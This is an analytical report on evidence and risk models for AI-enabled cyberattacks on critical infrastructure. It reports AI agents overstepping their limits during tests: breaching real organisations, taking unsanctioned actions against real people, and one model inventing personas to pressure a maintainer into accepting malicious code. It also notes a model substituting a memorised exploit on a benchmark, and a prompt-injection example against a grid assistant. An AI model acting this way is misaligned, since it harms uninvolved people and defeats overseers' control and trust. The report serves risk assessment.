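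Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) adds that a malicious software package created by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic blamed failures in both its security procedures and the models' behaviour. It gives no details of the organisations' defences, so it is unclear whether the breaches took great skill or only exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords.

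AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case in more detail. It covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models in July. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and another person who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. Ordinary human caution stopped the attack, but AISI considers that several cases came close to succeeding.

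These incidents show that models can find and attack targets outside a practice network, sometimes successfully, without human hackers directing them. A small group could not simply repeat them, because OpenAI's agents had the computing power of a leading AI company and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. None of the accounts describes an attack on OT.

The case of the unskilled hacker who breached 14 companies with commercial AI agents is closer to the small-group claim, because the attacker was the kind of person the claim describes and used models available to the public. But these breaches also fell well short of disrupting an essential service across a region.

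### Wider data on AI misuse

Single cases can't show how common AI-enabled attacks are. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each user did to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The most common use of Claude was developing tools such as malware, which 574 accounts (69 percent) did. Only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

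Most of these users were therefore preparing attacks, and few had a model working inside a network, as happened in Monterrey. That balance may be changing. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The rise is too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain part of it.

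The researchers also found only a weak correlation (0.28) between users' technical skill and the rest of their risk score. They take this as a sign that users don't need to be highly skilled to get a lot of help from AI. But the score combines the user's intentions, the model's potential contribution and the actual or possible harm. It doesn't measure whether the attack succeeded or what the user could have done without Claude. Claude also graded the users' skill from their requests, so an expert who asked short, simple questions might have looked like a beginner.

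The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the accounts are not a random sample of attackers, or even of the accounts Anthropic banned. The analysis also uses the parts of ATT&CK that cover ordinary computers and phones, so it doesn't show how many users asked about industrial equipment.

Verizon, a US telecommunications company, publishes a widely cited annual report on data breaches, and its 2026 edition includes some of Anthropic's results. Anyone who cites both publications for those results counts the same accounts twice.

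Orange Cyberdefense, a European security company, starts from attacks instead of users. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian report on an analysis by the *Financial Times*, gives its count of cyber-extortion incidents, in which criminals demand money from their victims:

| Period | Extortion incidents | Active groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 1,500 | 33 |
| 2025 | 7,100 | 114 |
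| First nine months of 2026 | About 7,500 | Not reported |

At that rate, 2026 would end with about 10,000 incidents, 41 percent more than in 2025. The average increase between 2020 and 2025 was about 36 percent a year. The number of incidents is therefore growing only slightly faster than before, with no sudden jump that would suggest AI had transformed extortion.

Charl van der Walt, who leads the company's security research, says that none of the incidents his team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. This is a demanding standard, which even the 2025 espionage campaign would not meet, because people directed parts of it. The team also may not have analysed all 7,500 incidents, so its finding doesn't rule out fully automated attacks among the rest. If it had examined a random 100 and found none, the true share could still be as high as 3 percent, or more than 200 incidents.

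### How publicity and detection distort the record

A possible role for AI makes an attack more newsworthy, which encourages exaggeration. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* said in its headline that hackers were using AI-generated malware to "hit" US infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale". But the US agencies had described preparations, and had not said the scale was unprecedented.

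Repeated reports of one attack can also make it look like several. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an entry in its incident database, contains an AI-written summary of the Monterrey intrusion. The entry's classification is based on a press article, so it doesn't independently confirm what Gambit Security and Dragos found. A database that relies on the press will also tend to miss attacks that journalists never hear about.

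Some widely reported incidents may not have been attacks. Food spoiled in refrigerators at US military bases over the summer, and news reports said officials suspected Iran. In November, however, Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not confirmed hackers were responsible.

Poor detection has the opposite effect, because it hides some attacks that use AI. The Monterrey case is public because investigators recovered the attacker's files, and a more careful attacker would have left fewer. Anthropic can see misuse of Claude, but nobody has central logs for an open-weight model run on a criminal's own computer. Taiwanese researchers say Chinese state-sponsored hackers using AI now launch more than twice as many attacks as before, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Center for AI Safety. The hackers mostly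 use DeepSeek's models, so much of this activity would not appear in US developers' logs.

The most capable attackers may also be the hardest to observe. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who helped stop the WannaCry worm in 2017, told the *Financial Times* that major powers prepare tools for future operations, so outsiders see only what those states choose to use. He also points out that criminals seldom spend money on zero-days when a deceptive email will get them in for free. A lack of AI-built zero-days in criminal attacks is therefore weak evidence that criminals couldn't obtain them.

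Counts of confirmed AI use probably understate how many attackers use AI, while headlines often overstate how much it contributed. These errors concern different things, so they don't cancel out. Nobody knows how many attacks went undetected, so readers can't work out from either error how much to adjust the total.

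## From a model's abilities to damage across a region

To estimate how much damage AI-enabled attacks are likely to cause, assessors describe one kind of attack in detail, judge how often people would try it and how often they would succeed, and estimate what the damage would cost. Test scores and past incidents don't provide this estimate, because scores describe what a model did in a laboratory and the attacks so far have been much smaller than the ones people fear.

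### The calculation

The assessor chooses a scenario with a specific attacker, target and outcome, then lists the steps the attacker must complete. For each step, the assessor estimates the chance of success, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying these chances gives the chance that a whole attempt succeeds. Expected annual harm is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

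Doing this once without AI and once with it shows how much harm the AI adds. The numbers below are invented, for criminal gangs attacking utilities:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of success | 1 percent | 3 percent |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $60 million |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $162 million |

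The expected harm rises eightfold, even though no single factor more than triples. A test score is direct evidence only about the chance of success. The number of gangs and attempts depends on money, motive and fear of arrest.

Errors multiply as well. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, independently of the others, the result could be wrong by a factor of about nine, giving a range of $18 million to $1.5 billion.

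Damage also may not grow in proportion to what attackers can do. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) simulated attacks on New York State's grid. A cyberattack alone caused no power shortfall, but the same attack during a heatwave left 2.4 gigawatts of demand unmet and cost the state's economy $2 million. Doubling the attacker's resources raised the shortfall ninefold and the losses tenfold, to about $20 million, which is still small for a state's economy.

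### A $100 billion attack on the US grid

The most useful worked scenario is in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The paper examines an attack that causes $100 billion in economic damage. It estimates that causing that much damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record.

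A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours. In Ukraine in 2015, about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. The ratio is about 12,000, or four orders of magnitude. A customer is usually a household or business rather than one person, so the true ratio is lower, about 5,000 if there are 2.5 people per customer.

The cost is harder to check. GovAI's figures imply that a week-long outage would cost about $1,000 per person. Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack* cites an estimate by Dragos and the consulting firm Brattle Group that an outage costs nearly $39 million a day for every 100,000 customers. With two or three people per customer, a week-long outage for 100 million people would cost between $90 billion and $140 billion, close to GovAI's figure.

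*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, gives an older, much higher estimate. It describes a hypothetical attack that disables 50 power generators in the northeastern United States. Fortune (2015) reports that the blackout would last about four days, affect 93 million people and cost $243 billion. That is about $650 per person per day, more than four times GovAI's rate. The Lloyd's figure includes indirect losses, which may explain part of the difference. Careful estimates of damage can therefore differ severalfold, even without accounting for AI's abilities.

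GovAI analyses two ways to cause such a blackout. The first is to physically damage critical equipment, which could cause a long outage because some of the equipment is hard to replace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, notes that replacing transformers can take years. The second is to trigger a cascading blackout, in which each failure overloads or disconnects more of the grid, and then keep the power off. A cascade can spread quickly, but operators start restoring power immediately, so the attacker must keep disrupting the recovery for days.

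According to GovAI, neither route has a single narrow technical bottleneck. Attackers appear to be limited by their capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. They would need people who can break into networks, people who understand each installation and people who can time the whole operation. If this is right, no test of one skill, such as writing exploits, can show when the $100 billion attack becomes possible.

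GovAI also concludes that the scenario is a poor trigger for expensive safeguards designed specifically against it. A model that let less skilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably also pose more serious risks in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out without AI, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to deter them outside wartime.

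The first argument holds only if developers have thresholds in those other fields and a model would cross them in time. A model trained mainly for hacking might not. The second depends on victims being able to identify the attacker. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that stealthier attacks would weaken the threat of retaliation. But the French government attributed October's refrigeration attack to a particular Iranian unit, so at least some modern attacks can still be attributed.

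GovAI prefers to set thresholds at attacks that cause $10 billion in damage, which it considers qualitatively easier to carry out. At the same cost per person-hour, such an attack on the grid would leave ten million people without power for a week, or 100 million for about 17 hours. That is still about 500 times the Ukrainian blackout in person-hours, again counting 2.5 people per customer. But models would reach that threshold earlier, when safeguards could still prevent the larger attack, and NotPetya, though not a grid attack, is already estimated to have caused that much damage.

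### Whether AI agents could supply the coordination

If coordination is the limit, many copies of a model might overcome it by doing the work of a state's staff. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for RAND, argues that they could do much of that work. He says cyberattacks have not had broad, lasting effects because attackers struggled to predict the results, to work within secrecy rules and to assemble enough experts. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts, which he considers the most important of the three obstacles. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, likewise says that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that this limit is disappearing.

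The strongest evidence for this view is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 OpenAI agents divided the work among themselves. But they had only one target, and nobody has published a test in which agents must prepare attacks on many separately run networks, keep them all secret and launch them at the same time.

Attackers have already reached many sites without any known help from AI. The French refrigeration attack affected about 700 businesses in one night. *What the Poland Grid Attack Reveals About Battery Storage Risks* (Narezzi, 2026) describes a December 2025 attack on roughly 30 Polish energy sites, including wind and solar farms. The number of sites may therefore matter less than how much they differ. Exploiting a weakness shared by 700 refrigeration systems requires much less coordination than attacking three different systems, as in the 2015 Ukrainian attack.

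GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, raised this problem in 2019. Its report *Critical Infrastructure Protection* recommended that FERC, the federal energy regulator, study a coordinated attack on targets spread across the country. It also recommended that FERC use the findings to consider whether to change its threshold for requiring sites to meet the full set of security standards.

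Agents would make the labour much cheaper, though not free. Suppose each target needs the equivalent of ten weeks of skilled work, at a billion tokens a week and the earlier price of about $1,200 per billion. Preparing 100 targets would then cost $1.2 million. The five-person team with $100,000 could prepare only eight, but a successful ransomware gang could afford all 100. Either group would still need equipment for rehearsals and a way to find out whether a plan that works in a simulator would work at the plant.

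Running many attacks at once also gives defenders more chances to notice. Suppose each site has a 2 percent chance of discovering the intruder during the preparations and warning everyone else. The operation would have a 36 percent chance of staying secret with 50 sites (0.98⁵⁰) and only a 2 percent chance with 200. If all the agents use the same model, they may also make the same recognisable mistakes, so one discovery could help defenders find the rest. An attacker can prepare extra sites to compensate, but that makes discovery more likely.

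### What detection does to a test score

Detection matters even at a single site. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of succeeding each time it attacks a network, and its users can try ten times. If nobody notices the failures, they will succeed at least once 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Now suppose that defenders notice half of the failures and expel the attackers for good. After each attempt, the attackers have a 35 percent chance of having failed but still being able to continue (0.7 × 0.5). The chance that they ever succeed falls to 46 percent:

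0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + … + 0.35⁹) ≈ 0.46

The table gives the same calculation for weaker and stronger models.

| Chance per attempt | Never expelled | Expelled after half of failures | Expelled after 90 percent of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 80 percent | 26 percent | 16 percent |
| 30 percent | 97 percent | 46 percent | 32 percent |
| 60 percent | Over 99.9 percent | 75 percent | 63 percent |

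Halving the model's score from 30 to 15 percent lowers the attackers' overall chance of success only from 97 to 80 percent. If the score stays at 30 percent but defenders expel the attackers after half of their failures, the chance falls to 46 percent. Detection therefore matters more than the score when attackers can try repeatedly, but most of the scores described earlier come from networks where nobody could expel the model.

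The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. If "30 percent" means that the model can break into three networks in ten and always fails at the other seven, trying ten times at one network doesn't help. Attackers expelled from one network can also try another. A gang that wants a ransom from any hospital could try ten, each with a 46 percent chance of success, and would almost certainly succeed at least once. An attacker trying to black out a region needs particular sites and has fewer alternatives, so detection protects better against regional attacks than against ordinary extortion.

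### Nine models of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the full calculation to nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. It uses past incidents and expert review to estimate the risk without AI, then estimates the risk with two levels of AI: the best systems of October 2025, and a hypothetical system that could solve every task in two benchmarks. The benchmarks are Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them.

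No data show how an AI's ability to solve an exercise changes the success rate of real attacks, so the researchers used a Delphi panel, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their numbers. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. For each factor, the experts imagined attackers with an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty, and gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. One scenario required 50 such sets of estimates from each expert in each round.

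That workload limited the panel to one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, including both infrastructure scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compound, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. The human panel isn't a reliable standard either. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it.

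In the models, risk was higher with the AI of October 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. Part of this fall is an artefact of the formula the researchers used to convert estimates into averages, (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the best guess without AI is 10 attacks a year, with a range from 2 to 100. The average is about 24. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 12 but narrows the range to between 5 and 25, the average falls to 13, because the drop in the highest estimate outweighs the rise in the other two.

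The infrastructure scenarios involve attackers at the level of "leading cyber-capable institutions", such as state hacking units. In one, they cut off tens of thousands of customers of a medium-sized utility for hours or days. In the other, they attack a large utility serving several states. The simulated experts expected AI to draw more attackers to large targets, but to increase successful attacks on them less than on small targets.

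These scenarios can't settle the small-group claim, because Murray and colleagues left out attacks on infrastructure by amateurs, which they considered unrealistic. They also acknowledge that their method works badly for attacks that don't yet happen. If no beginners attacked power grids before AI, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any number still gives zero. An assessor has to estimate the number of such attacks directly, without past cases.

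The risk models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't improve, which raises the estimated risk. They handle rare, very large losses poorly and are based on AI that predates Mythos Preview, which probably lowers it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions cause a disagreement.

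### The battery study

Centrii, a company that assesses security risks for energy operators, published a much bolder forecast in August 2026. It modelled attackers who take over many of the large batteries that help keep a grid in balance. Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026) gives the main results:

| | Texas | United Kingdom |
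|---|---|---|
| Batteries needed | About 1,500 (5.4 percent) | About 400 (29 percent) |
| People affected | 30 million | 67 million |
| Damage | $12 billion to $65 billion | £2 billion to £10 billion |

The damage in Texas comes to between $400 and $2,200 per person, roughly ten times the British figure. At GovAI's rate, the Texan blackout would have to last between three and 15 days to cause that much damage. Centrii's chief executive, Rafael Narezzi, says the cascade would unfold in under two minutes and the attack wouldn't damage the batteries. He is describing how a blackout starts, but GovAI's analysis suggests that keeping the power off is a separate and difficult task.

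Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* found another inconsistency. The same document estimates that 11 to 21 compromised units could destabilise a regional grid, compared with about 1,500 for Texas. The two figures are for different networks, but the document doesn't reconcile them, and an attack on 20 units would be far easier to organise.

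The forecast is best known for estimating a 92.1 percent chance of at least one major attack, affecting a million people or more, by 2031. Over five years, that implies about a 40 percent chance each year. Centrii ran 10,000 simulations, but these only show what follows from its assumptions. More runs would reduce random variation in the estimate but wouldn't correct any errors in those assumptions. Centrii says the underlying model is peer-reviewed, but reviewers can check a method without being able to confirm how often attackers will compromise batteries.

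History gives some reason to doubt the 40 percent figure. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported in March that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. If the risk had been constant since 2010, 16 years without such a breach would be hard to reconcile with an annual chance above about 17 percent. The risk may be rising, as a senior energy official told McDonnell, and large battery fleets are new. These are reasons to expect the risk to change, but they don't show that it is 40 percent.

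The case for protecting the batteries depends on the estimated 92 percent chance of a major attack within five years. Centrii puts the cost of bringing the Texan fleet up to an international security standard at $800 million to $2.8 billion. In its model, certification and quarterly drills cut the chance of a major attack by a third, to 61.4 percent. With damage of at least $12 billion, that reduction would be worth at least $3.7 billion. If the true chance were 5 percent, cutting it by a third would be worth between $200 million and $1.1 billion, and might not cover the cost. Centrii sells help with such decisions, so a buyer should ask for the result at several starting probabilities.

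### Repair and the time to exploit

All these estimates would fall if defenders repaired flaws before attackers could use them. AI helps, since models can write fixes as well as exploits. But maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by November. Even after a software library is patched, the equipment manufacturer has to include the fix in its product, and the infrastructure operator has to test it and wait for a chance to install it. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by Australia's national science agency CSIRO, lists old systems, continuous operation and few opportunities for testing as obstacles.

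Attackers need less time than before to turn a published fix into an exploit, but the figures people cite for this often measure different things. WannaCry's 59 days ended with an attack on real victims, while Mythos Preview's fastest time of about an hour ended with an exploit in a laboratory. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of about 1,400, which is therefore not a reliable measure of the speedup.

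An average "time to exploit" depends on which flaws it includes, so it is worth checking the source. The average may leave out flaws that attackers never exploited. It may also include zero-days, which attackers exploit before a fix is released. These count as negative times and can pull the average below zero even if attackers have become no faster at studying fixes.

Faster exploitation affects offices and plants differently. Suppose AI cuts an attacker's time to exploit from 59 days to one. An office that installs fixes after 30 days used to be safe from such attacks and is now exposed for 29 days. A plant that waits 180 days for its next maintenance period was already exposed for 121 days and is now exposed for 179. Faster patching would help both, but it would not protect controllers that accept commands from anyone.

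### Recovery

Because harm grows with the length of an outage, faster recovery can reduce it as much as prevention can. If operators restored power after one day instead of seven, the $100 billion attack GovAI describes would cost about $14 billion at the same rate. Ukrainian engineers kept the 2015 outage to six hours by switching substations by hand. A cyberattack can't block manual switching, but the equipment must still allow it and enough staff must know how to do it. An attack on hundreds of sites would also stretch repair crews that could easily handle an attack on three companies.

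Governments can help set priorities. *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies* explains that in 2015 the US Congress gave the secretary of energy broad powers to use when the president declares a grid security emergency. But CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* finds that US agencies need to coordinate better even in smaller cyberattacks, and recommends a dedicated operations centre and a lead agency with more authority.

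### Who gains, and when

The security writer Bruce Schneier told Transformer in 2025 that AI's ability to find vulnerabilities would benefit defenders in the long run. Both sides can find the same flaw, but a defender who finds it can remove it for good. He imagined that within ten years programming tools might find flaws automatically, letting companies fix them before release. He called the period before then "kind of scary". He also said that AI's early results at breaking into networks were not great. The tests of 2026 have made that remark outdated, but his long-run argument doesn't depend on it.

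It does depend on fixes reaching the equipment. New software can benefit from better tools immediately, but a controller installed 15 years ago may stay in use for many more years. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that large companies are already building frontier models into their security work. Infrastructure operators can't simply copy them, according to Thapa and colleagues, because many security tools assume a controlled test environment and a model that can be inspected. Operators have to run equipment without interruption, often with AI they can't inspect. An AI assistant can also give attackers a new way in. In one of Thapa and colleagues' examples, an attacker tampers with the documents a grid operator's assistant reads, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks routine.

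Infrastructure operators are therefore likely to be among the last to benefit, while attackers can use stronger models as soon as they get access. The gap would be smallest for defences that operators can put in place without waiting for a manufacturer's patch, such as disconnecting a controller from the internet, replacing a default password, watching for unusual commands and practising manual operation of the plant.

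## Where official and expert assessments disagree

Many assessments of AI and cyberattacks by developers, governments and security specialists seem to conflict only because they address different questions. For example, OpenAI judged what one model can do with the right tools, while the International AI Safety Report described attacks that were already known.

### OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced, as a precaution, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

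OpenAI's explanation relies on the part of the Critical definition about finding and exploiting unknown flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, presents the evidence. The strongest evidence comes from two experiments in which experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it only for safety and to check its results.

In the first experiment, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. In the second experiment, Astra started as an ordinary user of a hardened operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

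Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks the model's training data may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published flaw from its training data instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra took control much more often on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

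The security company Irregular separately tested Astra on current software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. Because there were only seven, Astra's true success rate in that category could be as high as 41 percent.

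OpenAI and Irregular can both be right, because they tested different targets and OpenAI let up to 64 subagents work on each of its targets. However, the definition of Critical requires exploits for "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI has described complete takeovers of only two. OpenAI withholds the names of both products because users may not yet have a fix, so outsiders can't check how well protected the products were.

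OpenAI lists the disruption of industrial control systems as one of three catastrophic scenarios it considers. It says it assesses whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time or money that well-resourced attackers and "smaller operations" need. This is close to the small-group claim, but the system card contains no test on industrial equipment and no comparison of teams with and without the model. OpenAI's public account of its safeguards summarises a longer internal report, so the company may know more than it has published.

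The Critical rating also doesn't describe what most customers can do. Astra completed 2.4 percent of a set of tasks that required writing proof-of-concept exploits under the ordinary safeguards, and 92 percent with the access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. A small group would have to obtain that access or get around the safeguards.

### Anthropic and the government testers

Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are the first two steps of the claimed attack. Its researchers later concluded that one person without specialised expertise could turn published fixes into exploits. This finding is closer to the small-group claim, but it covers only exploits.

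Other people have repeated Anthropic's verdict, which can look like confirmation. For example, Steffenson, a manager at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, argues that society can no longer put off securing power grids and hospitals. He may well be right, but his evidence about Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's own announcement.

AISI was more cautious in April. It judged Mythos Preview able to attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

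A newer checkpoint completed AISI's industrial range in May, but that range had no defenders either, so the result left open whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* described that question as unresolved for both models. In July, AISI wrote that its ranges still lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. No post title in AISI's list up to 26 October announces a revised verdict.

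The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and technology ministry (DSIT) express a similar doubt in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (12 June 2026). They describe Mythos and GPT-5.5 as a "step-change" in cyber abilities, but caution that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of performance in practice.

The US testing body, CAISI, has mostly compared models with one another. It judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 and, together with AISI, found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models. These comparisons help show which abilities are available without a developer's permission, but not whether those abilities are enough to attack infrastructure. CISA has focused on actual attackers. In August, it and four other agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts to prepare attacks on Siemens controllers.

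### Public warnings

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the oldest of the three best-known public documents. According to TechInformed, it found that AI could help with several stages of an attack but could not reliably carry out long attacks without people. AI agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The reviewers added that nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish.

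Both findings are now out of date. In April, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step cyber range in three of ten runs, though the range had no defenders. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a person directing them. Anyone who cites the February report as evidence of what models can't do should also mention these later events.

On 22 June, the heads of six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. They write in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI lowers barriers for attackers and makes attacks faster and more complex. They expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and say that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

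The agencies don't explain what will happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interprets their sentence as a forecast that advanced hacking abilities will become available to the public within the year. The agencies may have meant that, but their statement doesn't mention public availability, critical infrastructure or small groups. It is mainly a call for company boards to install fixes faster, replace old systems and practise their response to an attack.

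The open letter of 27 August predicts that AI-enabled attacks will increase within months. Its signatories include Google, Cisco, IBM, SAP and Deutsche Telekom (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). Axios points out that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments.

Many signatories would also benefit if governments did what the letter asks, which is to pay for cyber defence and help expand "trusted access programs" faster. Through these programs, AI companies offer their strongest models to vetted customers. The warning could still be right. Small water utilities do lack money and staff, and the letter also asks AI companies to provide funding and hands-on help. But a long list of signatories with similar interests is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies.

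### Specialists and sceptics

Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, makes the best case that infrastructure owners can defend themselves. In July 2025, he told a congressional subcommittee that protecting industrial systems was achievable. SANS Institute's *Defense is Doable* summarises his argument that defence requires focus, visibility and a few basic security controls, but no special tools or huge budget.

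Lee's company, Dragos, has since become more concerned about speed. In the outline of his September 2026 webinar, *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026), Dragos describes AI as the fastest shift yet in threats to industrial systems. But it also promises to separate real changes from hype, and it still recommends the same kind of basic controls. Lee therefore seems to think that AI makes known attacks faster without making the known defences useless.

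Dragos noted when it joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing that most AI tools for finding flaws have been built and tested for office IT, which is another reason for caution. The partnership gives Dragos first-hand experience of Mythos Preview, but also a business relationship with the model's developer.

John Halstead of GovAI gave Transformer two reasons for scepticism in 2025: cyberattacks had done limited damage so far, and breaking into the most important systems requires many different skills and a lot of independent action in unfamiliar environments. Even the best human hackers fail to break into such systems, so he thought an AI that could do it would be close to matching people at most kinds of mental work.

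One weakness of the argument from past damage is that the damage depended on what attackers wanted as well as what they could do. States able to cause a long blackout have had good reasons not to, but people with less to lose might cause one if they could. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, told Transformer that there are no past data for an unprecedented technology, so people may feel safer than they are. Halstead's argument about skills has held up better, since no published test has covered the whole range of skills a regional attack would need. But he made it before Mythos Preview appeared, so it may not reflect his opinion of current models.

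Bruce Schneier told the same publication that he was "not worried" about AI's effect on cyberattacks, though he correctly predicted that its poor early results at breaking into networks would improve. The 2026 essay on his website questioned how exceptional Mythos Preview was.

Former officials disagree widely about what a large attack would look like. Axios' *What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like* (2026) collected their views in February. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure that an attack of unprecedented scale would come, perhaps within one year or five. Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, expected attackers to use familiar methods with more automation, and thought they wouldn't need new zero-days.

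Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, described the scenario closest to the small-group claim, in which a non-state group loses control of its AI agents and they attack a poorly protected service such as water. Part of this happened in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. But those agents belonged to a leading developer, and their target was not a water supply. Thomas Richards, who tests infrastructure security at UltraViolet Cyber, told Axios that only a state would have the resources for a large AI-enabled attack.

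### Disagreements that are only apparent

The International AI Safety Report and OpenAI's verdict on Astra can both be right. The report partly describes attacks that people had reported by February, while OpenAI's verdict describes the model's abilities in September, and a model can have abilities that no attacker has used yet. AISI's doubt about well-defended networks is also compatible with Anthropic's praise for the model's exploits, since an excellent exploit can still set off an alarm.

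Some disagreements come from careless retelling. Small Wars Journal (2026) wrote that the attackers in Monterrey used AI to move from the utility's office network into its industrial systems, and could not have done so without it. Dragos had found no evidence that they got into the industrial systems. Dragos adds to the confusion by promoting its paper, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, as an account of the first documented AI-assisted attack "on an OT environment". That description is accurate only if a failed attempt counts as an attack.

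The UK's description of a "step-change" seems to conflict with the testimony of Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He told Congress on 4 June that recent cyber abilities followed a long trend and were not a sudden jump (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). His main figures come from a test of ordinary programming. A forecast from early 2025 predicted a score of 87 percent on that test by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80 percent at the start of the year, and Mythos Preview later scored 93 percent.

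A model's programming skill is only a rough guide to its hacking skill. On Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, a noticeable jump but not a complete break with the past. The pace of progress is also a poor measure of the danger. Meserole himself calls the threat real, especially to small water, energy and health care operators that were once not worth a skilled attacker's time. The Forum's members include OpenAI and Anthropic, which might benefit both from appearing to have predicted events and from making their models sound extraordinary.

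### Whether undefended tests predict success on defended networks

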